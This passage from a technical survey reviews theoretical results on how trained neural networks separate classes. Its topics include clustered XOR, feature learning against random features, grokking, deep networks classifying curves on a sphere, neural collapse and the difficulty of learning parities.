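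Extra units make training less likely to fail. Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, trained networks with one hidden layer on a noisy version of XOR in 800 dimensions, for which four units are enough. With more than four, a larger share of 20 runs reached the best solution, although the successful runs were no more accurate. Finding the smallest network directly is NP-hard even for two classes, as *A Geometrical Approach to Constructing Neural Networks for Perfect Training-set Classification* (2026) notes. The paper instead builds the layers without training, for any number of classes, by splitting the data recursively much as Huang does.

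### How trained units solve XOR

Clustered XOR is the best-understood case in which training provably disentangles two classes. Put class $+1$ around the points $\mu_1$ and $-\mu_1$, and class $-1$ around $\mu_2$ and $-\mu_2$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are perpendicular and equally long. Consider a hidden unit with weight vector $w$ and output weight $a$. One step of gradient descent on $n$ points $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ changes $w$ by

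$$\frac{\alpha a}{n}\sum_{i:\,w\cdot x_i>0} g_i\,y_i\,x_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $g_i>0$ shrinks once the network classifies point $i$ confidently. Only points at which the unit is on contribute. If $a$ is positive, the unit moves towards active points of class $+1$ and away from active points of class $-1$.

Suppose $\mu_1=(1,0)$, $\mu_2=(0,1)$, and a unit with positive $a$ starts at $w=(0.1,\,0.05)$. The unit is on at $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, so the first step adds a multiple of $\mu_1-\mu_2$. If each step changes each coordinate by 0.1, $w$ becomes $(0.2,\,-0.05)$. The unit is now on at $\mu_1$ and $-\mu_2$, so the next step adds a multiple of $\mu_1+\mu_2$, and $w$ becomes $(0.3,\,0.05)$. The first coordinate keeps growing while the second stays near zero. Units with positive $a$ that start with a negative first coordinate grow towards $-\mu_1$, and units with negative $a$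 grow towards $\mu_2$ or $-\mu_2$. Together the units compute something close to $|\mu_1\cdot x|-|\mu_2\cdot x|$, so gradient descent has found two folds.

In many dimensions, a random weight vector is almost perpendicular to all four cluster means. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) prove in *Random Feature Amplification* that one large training step raises the cosine between a typical unit's weight vector and the means from order $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.01 for $d=10{,}000$, to a constant. Later steps remove the component along the wrong means. The number of units and the number of samples need not grow with $d$, and the trained network gives the correct label even to training points whose labels an adversary has changed. However, the result requires each cluster's radius to be a small fraction of its distance from the origin, and it only covers training the first layer with early stopping.

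Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, does not assume tight clusters. The data are random corners of a $d$-dimensional cube with coordinates $\pm1$, and the label is $-x_1x_2$, so the other $d-2$ coordinates are noise as large as the signal. Both layers train at once by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a fresh batch of examples at each step. While the network's output is small, the units evolve almost independently, and the useful part of many weight vectors grows by a constant factor per step. This part starts as a share of about $1/\sqrt d$, so it dominates after a number of steps proportional to $\log d$. The output weights of the aligned units then grow too, which speeds up the growth of those units, so only a small fraction of units need to align first. The total number of samples is of order $d$, up to powers of $\log d$. *Sharper Guarantees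 for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) replaces the ReLU activation with squaring and shows that order $d$ samples are enough, with a constant number of units and about $\log d$ large steps.

In both of these settings a gap separates the classes. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) instead draws the inputs from a Gaussian distribution, so points of opposite classes lie arbitrarily close together and no network can separate the whole classes with a positive margin. The units still gather into four blocks, one for each direction, and on the order of $d$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, are again enough. With high probability, the trained network correctly classifies a new point whose first two coordinates both exceed a fixed threshold in absolute value. The bound on the average loss is much weaker, shrinking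 like $1/\sqrt{\log\log d}$, which is still about 0.6 for a million dimensions.

### Fitting the sample before separating the classes

A network can separate its training points long before it learns to separate the classes in general. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies training on data with far more dimensions than points and a constant fraction of the labels flipped. After one step, the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, but does no better than guessing on new points. Later in training, its test error falls almost to zero while it still fits every training label. Researchers call this delayed jump in test accuracy grokking.

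The network separates the training points early because the input has so many dimensions that a hyperplane can already split them, and after one step the network is approximately such a linear classifier. It classifies new points correctly only once its units have aligned with the cluster means. The theorem covers only the first $\sqrt n$ steps, so it doesn't establish whether this solution lasts.

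| Source | Two-class data in $d$ dimensions | Samples | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues | Four tight clusters, some wrong labels | Need not grow with $d$ | Need not grow with $d$ |
| Xu, Wang and colleagues | Four clusters, some wrong labels | $n$, with $d$ much larger than $n^2$ | At least order $n^{0.02}$ |
| Glasgow | Corners of a cube | Order $d$, up to logarithms | Between a power of $\log d$ and a power of $d$ |
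| Braun and Imaizumi | Gaussian, no gap | Order $d$, up to logarithms | A power of $d$ |
| Refinetti and colleagues | Four overlapping Gaussian clouds | Order $d$ | 4 |

### Trained units against fixed random ones

Fixed random features need about $d^2$ samples, while trained units need about $d$. For $d=1{,}000$, that is a million samples against a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms. The product $x_1x_2$ is one of 499,500 products of two distinct coordinates. A random layer represents all of them equally well, so the final linear classifier must learn from the data which one matters.

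Refinetti and colleagues argue that random features fail because a random layer acts almost linearly on the cluster centres. When the centres are at a fixed distance from the origin and the noise fills all $d$ dimensions, moving from one centre to another changes a random unit's input by only about $1/\sqrt d$. Over such a small range, the unit's average output is almost an affine function of the centre. The four centres therefore still form an XOR pattern after the random layer, and a linear classifier on top does no better than chance. Four trained units come close to the accuracy of a classifier that uses the true centres. Random features also work if the centres move outwards in proportion to $\sqrt d$, which is consistent with the earlier theorems on random layers, since those theorems require a gap between the classes. The derivation uses methods from statistical physics and isn't fully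 rigorous, but simulations in 1,000 dimensions agree with it.

Refinetti and colleagues say that their analysis extends easily to more than two classes, but the proofs above all treat two. Evidence on many clusters comes mainly from experiments. In *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022), the clusters sit at the corners of a hypercube, and some of the 800 trained units covered every cluster centre. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained one hidden layer of 4,096 units on 25 well-separated clusters, each with its own direction that determines the output. About 16% of the active ReLU units aligned closely with a single cluster, and about two thirds of those responded mostly to that cluster. With GELU, 78% of the active units aligned. The network predicted a number rather than a class, so the experiment shows that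 units can learn many clusters without cluster labels. It does not show that the clusters become linearly separable.

### Two curves on a sphere

For deep networks, the most complete guarantee concerns two classes that are curves. In *Deep Networks and the Multiple Manifold Problem*, Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright (2020) place two smooth curves on the unit sphere, at least an angle $\Delta$ apart, and train a ReLU network of depth $L$ and width $n$ on $N$ random points from them. If $L$ is large enough for the geometry of the curves, $n$ is of order $L^{99}$ up to logarithmic factors, and $N\ge L^{10}$, then with high probability gradient descent produces a network that correctly classifies every point on both curves, including those outside the sample. At the largest allowed step size, this takes fewer than about $L^2$ steps.

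The proof follows the error $\zeta_k(x)$, the network's output minus the correct label after $k$ steps. In a very wide network, each weight barely moves, and the error approximately obeys

$$\zeta_{k+1}(x)=\zeta_k(x)-\tau\int\Theta(x,x')\,\zeta_k(x')\,d\mu(x'),$$

where $\tau$ is the step size and $\mu$ the distribution of the data. The function $\Theta$, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a weight change that corrects the output at $x'$ also changes the output at $x$. The error shrinks quickly if it consists mostly of patterns that $\Theta$ amplifies strongly. To show this, it is enough to find a small function $g$ such that applying $\Theta$ to $g$ gives approximately the initial error. Buchanan and colleagues call $g$ a certificate, and their theorem assumes that one exists.

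Depth helps because it makes the kernel more local. Their formula implies that for two points 0.1 radians (about six degrees) apart, the kernel is at 85% of its peak at depth 10 but only 45% at depth 100. A deep network can therefore raise its output on one curve without raising it as much on a nearby part of the other. Width instead keeps the kernel of a random network close to its average.

The setting is restrictive. Ignoring constants, a network of depth 10 would need $10^{99}$ units per layer. The only curves for which the 2020 paper constructs a certificate are two circles around a common axis. On an ordinary sphere, such circles lie in parallel planes, so a plane between them separates them without any disentangling.

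Wang, Buchanan and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Networks Provably Classify Data on Curves*, fill this gap. They construct certificates for almost any two smooth closed curves that do not touch, as long as no two points are more than 90 degrees apart. This includes interlocked curves, which can lie on the sphere in four dimensions. The required depth grows exponentially with the product of the curves' length and maximum curvature, and also grows if a curve often loops back close to itself. Under this analysis, even two wiggly curves that a hyperplane could separate may need a deep network. Wang, Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge that this looks too pessimistic. Width and sample size depend on depth as before.

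The problem remains open for classes with more than one dimension and for more than two classes. Wang, Buchanan and colleagues cite an estimate of 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10, so the theorem is far from covering image data. It also doesn't describe how units learn useful directions, because it depends on the weights staying close to their random starting values. Its conclusion is closer to the results for random layers, where Liu and Yang already guarantee that two sufficiently wide untrained layers separate bounded classes that have a gap between them. The curve theorems add that ordinary gradient descent on all the weights, using a finite sample, produces a classifier that is correct on the whole of both curves.

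### Why each layer may compress by the same factor

The theory of deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, covers any number of classes. These networks can't disentangle classes, but they can shrink classes that are already separable. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses them to explain why the spread within classes falls by a nearly constant factor per layer, a pattern He and Su measured with separation fuzziness.

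They assume $K$ classes of $n$ training points each, with at least as many input dimensions as points and all points nearly perpendicular. The trained network must fit the labels exactly with the smallest possible overall matrix. In addition, its layers must be balanced, so that they stretch the data by matching amounts, and each layer must have $K$ strong directions, with a small stretch factor of about $\varepsilon$ in nearly all the others. To fit the labels, the layers together must stretch the strong directions by about $\sqrt n$, so each of $L$ balanced layers contributes a factor of about $n^{1/(2L)}$. The class means lie along strong directions and the differences within classes mostly along weak ones. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance therefore changes at each layer by a factor of about

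$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n^{1/L}}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.3$, six layers and 100 points per class, the factor is about 0.04. Wang, Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far apart the directions of the class means are, and this bound rises linearly with depth.

Equal factors follow almost directly from the assumption of balance, so the explanation depends on whether training produces balanced layers. Wang, Li and colleagues prove that it does in a narrow case. The inputs must be exactly perpendicular and there must be as many of them as dimensions, all hidden layers must start as rotations scaled by the same factor, and training must use infinitesimal steps and reach a global optimum. Then $\varepsilon$ equals the initial scale. Directions that the labels don't use stay as small as they began, so smaller initial weights give stronger compression.

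The support for nonlinear networks is experimental. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a network with three ReLU layers followed by five linear layers on CIFAR-10. The classes were almost linearly separable after the early layers, and the linear layers then compressed them much as later ReLU layers do. The theory may therefore explain the late layers of a classifier, but it doesn't cover how the earlier nonlinear layers make the classes separable.

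### Why collapse is optimal

The usual explanation of neural collapse, the unconstrained features model, leaves out the early layers. It treats the last hidden layer's output for each training point as a free variable, and minimises the loss over these features and the final weights together, with a penalty on the size of both. If two points in a class have different features, replacing both with their average reduces the size penalty and can't raise their combined loss, because the usual losses are convex in the features. At the optimum, all points in a class must therefore have the same features. For $K$ classes of equal size, one can also prove that the class means form a regular simplex after centring. Researchers have proved that gradient descent reaches this state in several versions of the model.

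The model applies equally to random labels, since nothing connects the features to the inputs. It can therefore explain why training points collapse, but not why new points would too. Critics also object that free features move differently during training from those of a real network, and that some arrangements of features are harder for a real network to produce than others. Researchers have extended the model by placing several linear or nonlinear layers on top of the free features, but the features still don't depend on the inputs.

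*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) connects the model to complete networks and real inputs. Its theorem covers $K$ balanced classes and networks with skip connections and layer normalisation, which rescales each feature vector to a fixed length. If identical inputs always have the same label, every global optimum of the penalised loss approaches neural collapse as the number of blocks grows.

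A deep enough network can move the features into place with almost no weight penalty. Suppose the features must travel a total distance of 1 through $L$ blocks. If each block has one weight matrix, its size need only be about $1/L$, so the sum of the squared sizes is about $L\cdot 1/L^2=1/L$, which vanishes as $L$ grows. If each block multiplies two matrices, each must have size about $1/\sqrt L$, and the sum stays near 2. This matches the theorem's condition that, for blocks with two matrices, the penalty must itself weaken as the network gets deeper. Very small residual steps cannot fold space, but the theorem doesn't require folding because it concerns a finite training set.

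A theorem about global optima doesn't show that training reaches one, though Súkeník and colleagues found more collapse in deeper networks in experiments with image datasets. Most theory that follows complete networks through training covers at most three layers or makes strong assumptions. For example, *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) treats a special kind of linearly separable data.

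### Parity and other slow tasks

XOR is the parity of two bits, and gradient descent fails on the same kind of task with more bits. Suppose the input is $d$ random bits, and the label is whether the number of ones among $k$ particular bits is odd or even. A small network with $k$ ReLU units can compute this label. One affine function counts the ones, and the ReLU units turn the count into a zigzag that alternates between the two labels.

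Training has to discover which bits determine the label, and the gradient contains almost no information about them. For squared loss, the labels affect the gradient only through their correlation with certain fixed functions of the input. The parities of different sets of bits are uncorrelated, so no function can correlate noticeably with many of them. If $d=50$ and $k=10$, there are about ten billion candidate sets, and the typical correlation between a function of average size 1 and the true parity is at most about $10^{-5}$. It takes around ten billion samples to distinguish a signal this small from chance. The difficulty comes from the training method, since without label noise about 50 examples are usually enough to find the right set by solving linear equations in binary arithmetic.

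Glasgow reviews how the number of samples needed grows with the input dimension $d$. Kernel methods need order $d^D$ samples to learn a polynomial of degree $D$. For SGD on standard networks, Abbe and colleagues conjecture order $d^{\max(\ell-1,\,1)}$, where the leap $\ell$ is roughly the largest number of new coordinates that training must discover at once. XOR has a leap of 2, which gives order $d$ and agrees with Glasgow's theorem. A parity of ten bits has a leap of 10, so it would need order $d^9$. The function $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ also depends on several bits together, but its leap is only 1 because each term adds one new coordinate, so high degree alone doesn't make a function slow to learn. Other input distributions can also help. Braun and Imaizumi note that networks with one hidden layer can learn parities under suitable assumptions about the data.

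Signals can cancel in clustered data too. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) constructs a regression task in which one direction affects the output with opposite signs in two clusters, so its average effect over both is zero. It proves that a standard network, trained with a version of gradient descent that keeps weight vectors at a fixed length, fails to learn some of the signals. Standard networks did discover the clusters in the experiments of Abedsoltan and colleagues, but every cluster there had its own direction, so no such cancellation could occur.
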